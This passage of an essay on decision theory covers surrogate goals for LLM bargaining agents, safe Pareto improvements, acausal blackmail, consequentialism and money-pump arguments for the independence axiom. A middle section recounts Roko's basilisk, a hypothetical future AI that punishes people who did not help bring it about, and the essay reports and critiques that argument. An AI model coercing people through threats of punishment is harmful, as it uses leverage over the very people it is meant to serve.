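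Alice could instead be open-minded only when nobody could exploit it. This would stop the normal predictor from manipulating her, but she would then have to crash into a crazy one. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both safe from this kind of exploitation and optimal by the agent's revised beliefs, and they prefer the optimal rule. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader suggested that Alice avoid the problem by allowing from the start for possibilities she hasn't thought of. The reply was that this could prevent some bad commitments but wouldn't tell her what to do once she thinks of a specific possibility.

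A commenter on Soto's post defends open-mindedness on the grounds that an open-minded agent can decide to become closed-minded. If Alice has specific reasons to expect others to exploit her open-mindedness, she may conclude that she should give it up. This helps her only if she thinks of those reasons before the predictor forms his expectations about her.

### Making conflict less harmful

Other proposals aim to reduce the damage if nobody gives way, rather than determine who should. One is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he withdraws from the local market. Bob has an AI agent make such decisions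 for him, and tells it to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob suffers no harm.

Alice is no worse off than before, so she has no reason to oppose the arrangement, whereas a policy of refusing all threats would deprive her of what she hoped to gain. But the agent still gives in as often as before, so a surrogate goal could save a blackmail victim from the $1,000,000 loss but not from paying the $1,000. Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares about burned money, and even then she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against his business. However, someone who hasn't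 noticed the surrogate goal might then threaten the business anyway and meet more resistance than Bob would have wanted.

Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models would respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an equally costly ordinary threat. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than training it further on examples or using three separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. Because the prompts are separate, the last one can leave out the fact that the original threat was harmless, which might make the model less likely to give in. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. All the training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model, so they are weak evidence about how well training would work on current systems.

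A surrogate goal is a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer called a safe Pareto improvement in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however they would have played it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which one player has a third option, to concede. She has no reason to concede, because she gets 0 from it and always gets more by swerving. But conceding gives the other player 8, which the two could share.

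Before playing, they sign a binding agreement. Each will write down "dare" or "swerve", and the agreement says what they will then do. If he writes "dare" and she writes "swerve", for instance, she concedes and he gives her 3 of his 8 points. If both write "dare", they collide with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. The agreement changes the payoffs as follows:

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
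|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, which is never worse for either player. Because the agreement halves every difference between payoffs, making collisions less harmful doesn't make daring relatively more attractive. The players can therefore sign it without agreeing on who would have swerved. The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. They must also be able to make binding agreements before either throws away a steering wheel.

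Such agreements don't exist for every game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in a two-player game where the players can also commit to burning money, there can be one only if at most one of the payoff pairs they might otherwise have reached is efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Mechanical blackmail fails this test because "no threat" and "the victim pays" are both efficient, since payment only moves $1,000 from one person to the other. An agreement would have to leave both results unchanged. It must also rescale each player's payoffs by a rule of the form *mv* + *b*, and a rule of this form that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged. The agreement therefore couldn't reduce the $1,000,000 losses. Allowing the players to pay each other doesn't help, because this can't increase their combined total.

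They could get around this by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this makes an improvement possible in nearly every game in which the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. But it requires an outsider willing to bet on how the blackmail will end. A surrogate goal instead gets around the obstacle by giving the agent different preferences from the person it represents.

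*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. The programs compute what would happen if each followed its default strategy. If the result would be inefficient, they "renegotiate" to an outcome that is better for both. Two systems with incompatible ideas of fairness could then keep those ideas and still avoid a war. But the improvement is guaranteed only relative to what the same default strategies would have produced. If people choose more aggressive defaults because they expect renegotiation, they could lose some or all of the benefit.

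### Threats that a causal reasoner would ignore

In the blackmail cases so far, a follower of CDT has at least as much reason to pay as anyone else. But acausal reasoning might expose an agent to threats that a causal reasoner could ignore. Suppose someone in a distant part of the universe can never observe the victim or send her anything. He wants her to spend $1,000 on a project he values. He has modelled how she thinks, and if he predicts that she won't spend the money, he will do something in his own region that she considers as bad as losing $1,000,000. She has worked all this out by modelling him.

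A follower of CDT keeps her money, because nothing she does can affect him. A follower of EDT spends it if she thinks he predicts well, because spending it would be good news about what he has done. A follower of UDT or FDT also considers the link between her choice and his prediction, so she is in the same position as the victim in the first table. If he threatens only people who would comply, she should refuse. If she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that he does it to everyone who won't comply, she should spend the money. Even if she refuses, she has had to consider a threat that the follower of CDT could ignore.

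A LessWrong user called Roko posted the best-known argument about such threats in July 2010. It concerned an AI that would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. Roko suggested that such an AI might punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would encourage people to donate, making the AI more likely to exist. Roko presented this as a reason not to build such an AI. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* reports that users broadly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which led some outsiders to conclude that people on the site believed the argument. He later wrote that he had thought Roko's version obviously wrong but had worried that some variant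 might be dangerous.

The same page reconstructs the argument with two agents. Alice lives first and knows the source code of Bob, who will exist later. Bob will do things that Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Bob follows CDT, the threat is not credible. By the time he exists, Alice has already left him the money or not, so punishing her would waste resources, and she can tell this from his code. If Bob follows UDT, he may have a reason to punish her, because she runs an accurate model of him when she decides, and his policy determines what the model does.

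Only Bob, therefore, has to reason acausally. Alice could be an ordinary follower of CDT, because if she were certain that Bob would exist and carry out his threat, leaving him money would prevent the punishment through ordinary cause and effect. Bob's threat can thus work on people who reject the decision theories behind the argument, although a 2014 article in *Slate* claimed that the argument threatens only people who accept them. That claim would be true of the distant blackmailer who can never observe his victim.

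Alice must also be confident that an agent like Bob will exist, and she must model him accurately enough for her decision to depend on what he would really do. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that a future AI would most like people to *believe* that it will punish them, without actually having to do it. Unless Alice can tell a Bob who would really punish her from one who only seems likely to, he gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Yudkowsky thought that nobody knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. People also don't know which AI will exist or what it will want from them, and different possible AIs might make conflicting demands. These are the best answers to Roko for human beings, and they don't depend on anyone having a policy of refusing blackmail.

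Yudkowsky's reply to Roko in 2010 also relied on refusal. He described an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* similarly argues that no rational agent will attempt blackmail if it doesn't work. Ignoring blackmail is part of one equilibrium, but the first table has another, in which Bob punishes everyone who doesn't pay and Alice pays. To expect the equilibrium in which blackmail is ignored, Alice has to assume that Bob will adapt his policy to hers. Living before him doesn't guarantee this, because if she models him before deciding, she may adapt to his policy instead.

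In the same comment, Yudkowsky told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. This avoids the problem because Bob gains nothing by threatening someone who has no accurate idea of what he would do. People can easily follow this advice, but two AI systems that could model each other in detail might need such models to trade or cooperate, and a system that built them could no longer rely on ignorance for protection.

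## The case that these agents are still consequentialists

People who adopt a policy of refusing blackmail usually do so because of its results, which is the simplest reason to call them consequentialists. But an agent who refuses after the letter has arrived lets the program publish her secret when she could have stopped it by paying $1,000. Whether she is still a consequentialist depends on how we define consequentialism.

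### What the moral definition requires

Act consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* adds that this must also be what ultimately makes the act right. This definition allows different ways of ranking outcomes. A utilitarian like Jeremy Bentham ranks them by the balance of pleasure over pain for everyone, while an ethical egoist ranks them by how good they are for the agent. A blackmail victim who cares only about her own money can therefore be an act consequentialist.

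Whether these agents are consequentialists also depends on what an outcome includes. Utilitarians tend to count only what an act causes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. This includes facts about the act itself, such as whether it breaks a promise. It doesn't exclude a forecast that somebody made before the agent chose. On this reading, if the blackmailer would have left a refuser alone, being left alone is part of the outcome of refusing.

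Whether an agent who refuses blackmail satisfies the definition therefore depends on how one interprets its "if", which is also what the decision theories disagree about. Fiona, who follows FDT, and Carl, who follows CDT, could accept the same definition of act consequentialism and disagree only about what the outcome of refusing is.

A follower of UDT fits the definition less well, since she evaluates a policy and then does what it prescribes. But people who judge acts by outcomes already disagree about whether to judge an act alone or as part of a plan. In an example of Frank Jackson's, wonderful things will happen if someone raises both arms, dreadful things if she raises only her left, and otherwise things will be all right. She is free to raise both, but she knows that if she raises the left she won't raise the right. One view is that she should keep her left arm down, because raising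 it would lead to something dreadful, and another is that she should raise it, because that is part of the best thing she could do.

A narrower definition does exclude the refuser. According to *Deontology for Consequentialists*, an essay on LessWrong, consequentialists judge an act by what happens after it, while deontologists judge it by other things, such as promises, rights, or what would happen if others acted the same way more often. By this definition, someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may still be a consequentialist, since she gets the money after she chooses. But a victim who refuses with the letter in her hand knows that her secret will then be published, and her reason for refusing comes from a case that did not occur. *Deontology for Consequentialists* concedes that any definition of consequentialism will probably leave out something most people would count, so this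 one can't settle whether the refuser is a consequentialist.

### Short-sighted values and the wrong decision theory

The fullest statement of the affirmative case appeared on LessWrong in 2011. It answers a common kind of objection that describes a dilemma in which consequentialists supposedly have to choose some act, then points out that this choice has horrible results in the long run or when many people make it. The writer asks why consequentialists would choose the act if they can know it has these results. The objection doesn't work unless consequentialists care only about immediate results or follow CDT.

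The writer illustrates the problem of caring only about immediate results with a contest in which agents play a three-player prisoner's dilemma and earn children instead of points. Some agents follow timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, and care only about how many children they have. They have the most children by tolerating free riders, who then fill the later generations and hold back the agents' descendants. If the agents also care about distant descendants, they cooperate only when both other players share their theory, and they eventually crowd out the free riders. Their decision theory is the same in both versions, so the bad result came from what they wanted. The writer admits that this is only roughly right, because it could fail if the agents expect the game to end soon or care much less about later generations.

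Taking a longer view is often enough in ordinary life. A commenter describes a social worker who has seen friends leave a club with clients he knows to be HIV-positive. He can't warn his friends, because people would stop getting tested if they thought professionals revealed the results. A follower of CDT can accept this reasoning as long as a warning might become known, but she needs a different argument when nobody will ever find out.

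### The secret transplant

Judith Jarvis Thomson's transplant case is of this kind. A surgeon has five patients who will each die without a different organ. A healthy young traveller comes in for a check-up, and his organs are compatible with all five. If he disappeared, nobody would suspect the surgeon. She could save the five patients by killing him and transplanting his organs.

The 2011 post agrees that CDT would endorse a surgeon killing a patient if she were confident of keeping it secret, but timeless decision theory and UDT would not. If her theory endorsed the killing, other people could work this out and would know that they were in danger in any hospital run by someone like her. Many would stay away, whether or not she had ever killed anyone. The post argues that a consequentialist should therefore ask what would happen if everyone at least as clever as she is deduced what she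 would do.

Here the patients are the predictors, as the blackmailer is in the letter case. Suppose surgeons had 100 chances a year to kill in secret, and a policy of taking them would save 400 lives a year on balance, before counting the effects of suspicion. If suspicion of the policy led a million people to skip check-ups, and one in a thousand of them died as a result, 1,000 people would die and refusing to kill would be better. If only 100,000 people skipped check-ups, 100 would die and killing would be better.

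In Thomson's case, however, nobody suspects the surgeon, and several commenters raised this objection. The writer replied that every patient could miss the idea only if doctors understood such things far better than everyone else, because even if just one person in a thousand could work it out, those people could warn the rest. A critic doubted that the rest would understand the warning well enough to stop seeing doctors. Others answered that people will listen to a relative they trust even if they don't follow the argument, and that anyone who wonders how trustworthy doctors are is already asking the relevant question.

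These answers make complete ignorance unlikely, but the argument works only if patients' trust also depends on how this surgeon makes decisions. People trust hospitals largely because of laws, reputation and the absence of scandals, none of which would change if one surgeon killed one traveller and left no trace. FDT gives no weight to forecasts that rest only on such evidence, just as it gives none to a forecast based on the agent being Scottish. A commenter suggested that there is a link, because doctors come from the same society as their patients. If doctors were inclined to kill in secret, patients would probably think in similar ways and expect it. This is plausible, but nobody knows how to measure such a loose similarity, so it is hard to say whether the resulting loss of trust would outweigh four lives.

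The writer adds that UDT would tell the surgeon to refuse even if she knew that nobody suspected her, because in other possible worlds people do suspect her. She would let five patients die to spare one traveller, and the people who benefited would live only in worlds she knows are not hers. This is counterfactual mugging with lives in place of dollars, and it is no easier to accept when the loss falls on people other than the surgeon.

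A later commenter suggested a simpler way to protect the traveller. If the surgeon refuses to lie about such matters and kills him, she cannot deny it when asked. Even a follower of CDT would count that as a bad result of killing him. But her refusal to lie is then a fixed constraint that she has not derived from its consequences.

Another commenter changed the case to remove any effect on hospitals. In this version, a law lets the police search genetic databases for anyone whose organs could save five or more people, and openly kill them. Others objected that people would avoid genetic tests, hide from the police or damage their own organs. One of them said he would vote for the law if people could judge small risks calmly and these harms disappeared. Most people would still find it appalling, which suggests that fear and distrust are not their main reason for condemning the surgeon. The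 post's writer admits having no idea how moral intuitions should apply to a world where people didn't mind such killings.

The post concludes, without proof, that someone who values all consequences correctly and has a good decision theory will do at least as well as someone who follows any set of duties. A commenter called this an obvious tautology, since doing "well" means having better expected consequences. The conclusion rebuts the objection that consequentialism defeats itself, but not the objection that killing the traveller would be wrong even if everything went well.

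### Looking to results instead of a procedure

Some defenders go further and claim that followers of timeless decision theory or UDT are *more* consequentialist than followers of CDT. One LessWrong commenter argues that consequentialists care most about good outcomes, while deontologists follow the correct rules whatever the outcome. By this standard, people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem behave like deontologists, because they stick to a "decision ritual" that leaves them poorer.

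This accusation is unfair to two-boxers, because they take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. The same accusation can be made against refusers, since a victim who has received the letter and still won't pay is following a procedure that she can see will ruin her. Both sides care about results, but they disagree about which results to attribute to a choice.

The computer scientist Gary Drescher had already tried to derive ethics from Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma in *Good and Real* (2006). He regards choosing as a mechanical process. As Clark explains in a review also titled *Good and Real*, an agent works out what would be the case if she took each action, then selects one by her preferences. Drescher thinks that an action can be a means to something without causing it, a link he calls "subjunctive". It can therefore be rational to act for the sake of something that has already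 happened. Players in a prisoner's dilemma who understand this will cooperate, and Drescher generalises their reasoning into a defence of the golden rule based on self-interest.

A LessWrong commenter gives an example of how this might work between business partners. Someone who could cheat her partner without getting caught should consider that he is in a similar position. If she thinks cheating is the best choice, he is more likely to think so too.

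Clark didn't find the subjunctive link intuitive on a first reading, though he left open whether Drescher was right. Another review, *Good and Real (2009)*, accepts Drescher's conclusions but not his argument. The reviewer sees no reason to count a subjunctive link for more than a correlation unless it is causal, and prefers to say that taking one box *causes* the money to be there. On that view, refusing would cause the blackmailer to leave the agent alone, so even someone who counts only causal effects could approve of refusing. But few people would accept this kind of causation. Drescher later told a LessWrong contributor that he considered his approach inadequate.

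His argument also gives an agent no reason to help anyone, such as an infant, whose choices are unlike hers and who can't predict or reward her. A new decision theory can make cooperation rational for self-interested agents in more cases, but a surgeon who wants to protect all her patients has to care about them to begin with.

### The resemblance to Kant

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could also will as universal laws. A commenter on the 2011 post noted that this resembles Yudkowsky's advice to choose as though one controls the output of an abstract computation wherever it occurs, and worried that the new theories might inherit some of Kant's problems. Another critic on LessWrong objected that if imaginary results count as consequences, then Kant was a consequentialist too, and so is nearly everyone else.

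One reply is that Kantians and agents like Fiona consider different hypothetical worlds. A Kantian tempted to lie imagines a world in which everybody lies, though she knows that her own lie would not lead to it. Fiona imagines changes only in things that depend on her decision procedure. In a prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates with an exact copy of herself but betrays an opponent who will betray her whatever she does. If she instead chose the rule that would work best if everyone followed it, she would cooperate with both.

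The contrast is weaker once a threat has arrived. If a victim has received a letter but gives weight to the possibility that none came, she is considering a world she knows is not actual, much as Kant's agent does. But she chooses her rule by its expected results, so she will change it if they change. Fiona refuses a blackmailer who predicts accurately enough and pays one who doesn't. Someone who thought she had a duty never to give in to threats would refuse both.

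In another example from LessWrong, Doctor Evil credibly threatens to set fire to a school unless he gets $10 million. One person thought that nobody would deserve blame for refusing, even though children would die. Another commenter explained this by the results of a policy of refusing, because Doctor Evil would not bother to make the threat if everyone had committed to it. The judgement could also rest on a duty not to bargain with such people. The two explanations differ if he would burn down schools whatever people's policies were, because then only the duty would still support refusing.

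### Which situations count as the same

An agent who chooses for many similar situations at once has to know which situations count as similar, since no two are exactly alike. One commenter imagines a surgeon whose victim wears a red baseball cap made in 1953 and has $1.94 in his left pocket. If she is choosing only for cases with all these features, she can kill him without adopting a policy that anyone else has reason to fear.

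The answer in the 2011 post is that situations belong together when their differences hardly affect what is at stake. The cap doesn't matter, but it would matter if the victim's organs could save a thousand people. Someone objected that this is partly circular, because the agent has to know which differences affect the results before she can group cases. Yudkowsky's version has a related problem, because a trivial difference between two cases might make them different computations.

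An agent who chooses a complete policy doesn't have to group cases in advance. "Kill only people with red caps from 1953" is a policy, and she can compare it with the rest. It might do better than never killing anyone, because it would save a few lives and frighten almost nobody. The same is true of countless other narrow exceptions. Each is worth making on its own, just as each piece of Eve's apple is worth eating, but patients would avoid a surgeon who made them all. The best policy would add exceptions until another one would cause as many deaths through lost trust as it prevented, so it might include some killing. To find it, she would have to know how people would react to every possible list of exceptions, which is a factual question that no real surgeon could answer.

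### Whether the label becomes empty

Someone could call refusers consequentialists without any of these arguments by using a method philosophers call consequentializing, which turns almost any moral theory into one that ranks outcomes. The simplest version ranks the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. An act consequentialist who adopts this ranking will permit and forbid the same acts as the original theory. For example, the theory that people should keep the Ten Commandments because God wills it becomes the theory that outcomes are worse if the agent breaks a commandment.

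Sometimes the ranking has to differ from person to person. Most people think Abe shouldn't break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking one. Two broken promises seem worse than one, so an impartial ranking would favour Abe breaking his. But if Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, he can rank the outcome in which he keeps his above the one in which the others keep theirs. The method may not work for every theory. No ordinary ranking of outcomes can match a theory that treats act A as better than B, B as better than C and C as better than A.

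The philosopher Jamie Dreier concludes that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is empty. He thinks every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart, and that the two differ only as 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit. One can also convert consequentialist theories into other kinds. Utilitarianism becomes a Kantian theory on the assumption that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure on balance. Similarly, UDT becomes a theory of duty if one declares a duty to do whatever it recommends.

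*Deontology for Consequentialists* explains why two theories can give the same verdicts and still differ. Even if every animal with kidneys had a spine and every animal with a spine had kidneys, having kidneys wouldn't mean having a spine. In the same way, two theories can forbid the same lies for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a related objection to W. D. Ross, who argued that we should think broken promises bad only because it is wrong to break them. If so, their badness can't be what makes breaking them wrong.

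By this standard, Fiona differs from someone whose duty to refuse has been recast as a ranking of outcomes. That ranking could put every outcome in which the agent gives in below every outcome in which she is ruined, so even a follower of CDT would refuse. But Fiona would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, and she refuses because she expects refusers to lose less. Calling her a consequentialist is informative because she might have refused for some other reason.

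A similar trick leaves the ranking alone. One could define the outcome of an act as whatever would happen if everybody did the same, which would turn a version of Kant's test into consequentialism without giving anyone strange preferences. So for the label "consequentialist" to stay meaningful, an agent's view of how good each outcome is, and of how likely it is given each choice, must not depend on which choice one wants the theory to recommend. Fiona meets this condition when she relies on the blackmailer's known error rate. It is harder to say whether she meets it when she relies on what would follow if a mathematical function returned a different answer.

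In the looser sense common in writing on AI, a system is consequentialist if it selects actions by their expected outcomes, regardless of what makes acts right. In a recent exchange on LessWrong, two people disagreed about whether this covers agents that use logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT and UDT. One took consequentialist preferences to be about the state of the world after a decision is over. His critic thought that Yudkowsky means preferences about whole histories of the world, because on his view a decision influences which history is real, including parts that came before the decision. The first replied that decision theory is a separate matter, since Yudkowsky recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because people who do so end up with more money. This seems right about that problem, where the agent wants something that comes after her choice. He also pointed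 out that if preferences can be about anything at all, any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. Predicting what an AI system will do therefore requires knowing something about what it wants, as well as knowing that it is consequentialist in this sense.

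## The case that they have given up consequentialism

When decision theorists write about "consequentialism", they often mean separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still possible from that point on. A victim who refuses to pay after receiving the blackmail letter seems to violate it. Separability is also a premise in a well-known argument for maximizing expected utility, and followers of UDT and FDT choose by expected utility. Critics can therefore accuse them of rejecting the grounds for their own decision rule.

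The philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where separability is one of the assumptions. An agent who satisfies separability can remember everything that has happened and use it to predict what will happen next, but she can't treat what would have happened on a closed branch as a reason in itself. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* therefore overstates the restriction when it says that separability leaves agents without a memory.

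### From separability to expected utility

Expected utility theory can start from four axioms about preferences between lotteries. Completeness, transitivity and continuity roughly require an agent to rank all lotteries consistently and without sudden jumps. The fourth, independence, is the most disputed. If the agent prefers A to B, independence requires her also to prefer a chance *p* of A and otherwise C to a chance *p* of B and otherwise C, whatever C is.

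The economist Peter Hammond derived this axiom from assumptions about how people choose in decision trees, in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, states the result in its usual form:

dynamic consistency + separability → independence

An agent is dynamically consistent if, on reaching a later choice, she does what she planned to do there.

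Suppose an agent draws a ball at random from an urn containing 89 black balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is black, she gets nothing. If it is white, she chooses between a safe option that pays $1 million for certain and a risky option that gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

If someone offered her these two options outright, she would take the safe one. But before the draw, planning to take the safe option gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, while planning to take the risky one gives her a 10% chance of $5 million (11% × 10/11). She prefers the risky plan because she will probably get nothing either way, so she would rather try for the larger prize.

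Many people would sympathise with both preferences, but together they violate independence. Here A is the safe option, B is the risky one, C is getting nothing, and *p* is 0.11. No utility function fits both preferences. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of *v*. She prefers the safe option after a white ball only if 1 is greater than 10*v*/11, so *v* must be below 1.1. She prefers the risky plan before the draw only if 0.10*v* is greater than 0.11, so *v* must be above 1.1.

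Hammond's assumptions exclude this pair of preferences. Separability requires her to choose after a white ball as she would if there had been no draw, so she takes the safe option. Dynamic consistency requires her to have planned to do so, which means preferring an 11% chance of $1 million to a 10% chance of $5 million. The same reasoning works for any A, B, C and *p*.

The last step also assumes that the agent cares only about the chances a plan gives her, not about whether she gets them in one draw or two. The short formula leaves this assumption out. Without it, she could prefer the 10% chance in a single lottery and still prefer the safe plan here. Hammond does include the assumption, which he calls "consequentialism". It says that if two trees put the same consequences within reach, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both. He calls separability "consistency",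 which makes the literature confusing. Hammond later derived the axiom again from the idea that an agent should avoid consequences she can predict she will regret.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

An agent with these preferences has to give something up, and decision theorists distinguish three ways she might do so.

A naive chooser adopts whichever plan looks best without considering whether she will carry it out. Suppose she holds a ticket that commits her to the safe option if she draws a white ball. A trader charges her $1,000 to exchange it for a ticket that commits her to the risky one. If she then draws a white ball, he charges her another $1,000 to change it back. She ends up with the ticket she started with and is $2,000 poorer. If she draws a black ball, she gets nothing, as she would have with either ticket, and has lost the $1,000.

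A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would take the safe option after a white ball, so she doesn't count on the risky plan. This protects her from the trader's first scheme, and Kendiukhov originally wrote that such choosers are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley corrected him in a comment. On the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if she pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face. Sophisticated choosers sometimes do this, and Kendiukhov added a note saying so.

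*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) describes an agent who pays for a commitment she could have had for free. Before the draw, the trader offers to commit her to the risky option for $1,000, payable whatever ball she draws. She expects to take the safe option otherwise, so she compares an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million, less the fee, and she pays. But she could have had the same 10% chance without the fee by declining the offer and choosing the risky option after a white ball. Similarly, the sophisticated blackmail victim pays her bank $50 to block transfers, while a resolute victim gets the same protection for free.

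Another commenter on Kendiukhov's post tried to show that a trader could do this to a sophisticated chooser again and again. In this version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller values her life at $1 million but would not pay the driver $100 once in town, so he won't rescue her. She would give a trader $999,999 to promise her $100.01 if she pays the driver. The trader then offers her two cents not to pay, so she would again refuse to pay, and sells her another promise to change that. A reader replied that this works repeatedly only if she keeps failing to expect the trick, and that anyone who is wrong often enough will lose money.

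Foresight doesn't protect people with circular preferences either, such as the person who kept paying to swap one fruit for another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) note in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that a pump that works on agents who plan backwards from their last choice had already been known for two decades.

A resolute chooser picks the risky plan and keeps to it after a white ball. She refuses all the trader's offers and gets the 10% chance of $5 million without paying anything. But she gives up separability, because she turns down a sure $1 million that she would have taken if the draw had never happened.

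| Chooser | What she does after a white ball | Her chances before the draw | Can a trader pump her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the safe option, contrary to her plan | 11% chance of $1 million | Yes |
| Sophisticated | Takes the safe option, as she predicted | 11% chance of $1 million | Yes, by selling her a commitment |
| Resolute | Takes the risky option, as she planned | 10% chance of $5 million | No |

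This explains why Kendiukhov thinks money pumps don't justify the independence axiom. An agent who keeps to her plans is safe from them, whether or not her preferences satisfy independence.

### Risks that the agent has already run

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that resolute choosers need not be acting against their own preferences when they turn down the safe option. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. This preference violates independence, which implies that a toss between two equally good results is no better than either result. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again.

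If his mother had to ignore everything that is no longer possible, she would have to agree, and would never hand over the treat. Machina thinks she can reasonably say that Benjamin has had his chance. Her preferences now take account of the risk he ran, even though it is over. Similarly, someone who has drawn a white ball may still prefer the risky option because she has just run an 89% risk of getting nothing. Machina thinks it is a mistake to assume she must now want what she would have wanted without that risk.

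Hammond can reply that the mother is not violating anything. In his framework, whatever ought to affect a decision belongs in the description of its consequences, including regret and even the decision process. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different consequence from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her". After the toss, the mother can bring about the first, which is better, by giving Abigail the treat.

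Thornley says something similar about the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Independence rules out this combination, because both options in each choice share an 89% chance of the same outcome, and the two choices differ only in whether that outcome is $1 million or nothing. Thornley thinks the preferences can be rational if getting nothing would be especially disappointing after passing up a sure million. But then "nothing, plus disappointment" is a different outcome from "nothing", so the preferences don't violate independence.

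Kendiukhov objects that this makes the axiom impossible to violate, because one can explain away any pattern of choice by describing the outcomes in more detail. One of his readers suggested a test that removes the disappointment by giving the prize to a charity and never telling the person choosing what it received. Another reader said he would still choose as people do in the Allais paradox. He later said he would choose differently if the charity already had plenty of money, so his answer may only show how much he thinks a first million matters.

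Kendiukhov defends the usual Allais choices as a sensible response to all the risks taken together. He says that a sure $1 million gives the agent a floor, and that she has no floor to lose when she will probably get nothing. But he also says that a large safety net lets people take more risk elsewhere. A critic points out that this would predict the opposite choices, because people play safe when the 89% chance shared by both options pays $1 million and gamble when it pays nothing.

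Gustafsson argues that these preferences cost the agent money. A coin toss decides which of the two Allais choices she will face, and in each she must pay a small fee to get the option she prefers. She pays the fee either way, so before the toss she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, less the fee. The options she rejects would have given her the same chances without a fee. A resolute chooser would work this out before the toss and pay neither fee.

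Describing outcomes in more detail does little to help a blackmail victim who cares only about money. The fact that most people like her never get a letter doesn't make losing $1,000,000 any better for her. She could say that losing it as a committed refuser is a different and better outcome, but then even a follower of CDT with the same values would refuse.

### The case against being resolute

Thornley summarises Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice as a dilemma. If the agent still prefers the safe option after drawing a white ball, she acts against her preferences by taking the risky one, which seems irrational. If she has changed her preferences and now wants the risky one, she may be acting rationally, but that does not defend the preferences she started with.

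Kendiukhov answers that his ideal agent avoids both problems because, from the start, her preferences were about the whole course of events. These preferences never change and always favour continuing with the plan. This is close to Machina's view, and it answers the dilemma for someone who has such preferences. But most people who plan to gamble and then feel tempted by a sure million probably don't have them, since their preference for the safe option seems real when they have to choose.

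In his 2020 paper, Gustafsson also gives an argument without a trader. He assumes that an agent should never follow a plan if she prefers the prospect of another plan then available to her. Before the draw, this forbids her to follow the safe plan, because she prefers the risky one. After a white ball, it forbids her to follow the risky plan, because she now prefers the safe one. She has to follow one or the other, so she can't avoid breaking the rule. Gustafsson also assumes that rational preferences never force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality, and concludes that her preferences are irrational.

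Someone who agrees with Machina will reject the claim about what the agent prefers after a white ball is drawn. Gustafsson infers it from her preference between the two options on their own, which is legitimate only if the draw makes no difference to her preference. So the argument depends on something very like separability, and it will mostly persuade people who already accept that principle. The conclusion is also weaker than the standard independence axiom, which Gustafsson can derive only by assuming completeness and transitivity, among other things.

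A critic of Kendiukhov argues more directly for separability, on the grounds that an agent who violates it does worse by her own preferences than she could have done from the point at which she chose. People object to money pumps because their victims end up with less than they could have had, so it seems odd to treat that loss as disastrous but accept the same kind of loss for the sake of being resolute.

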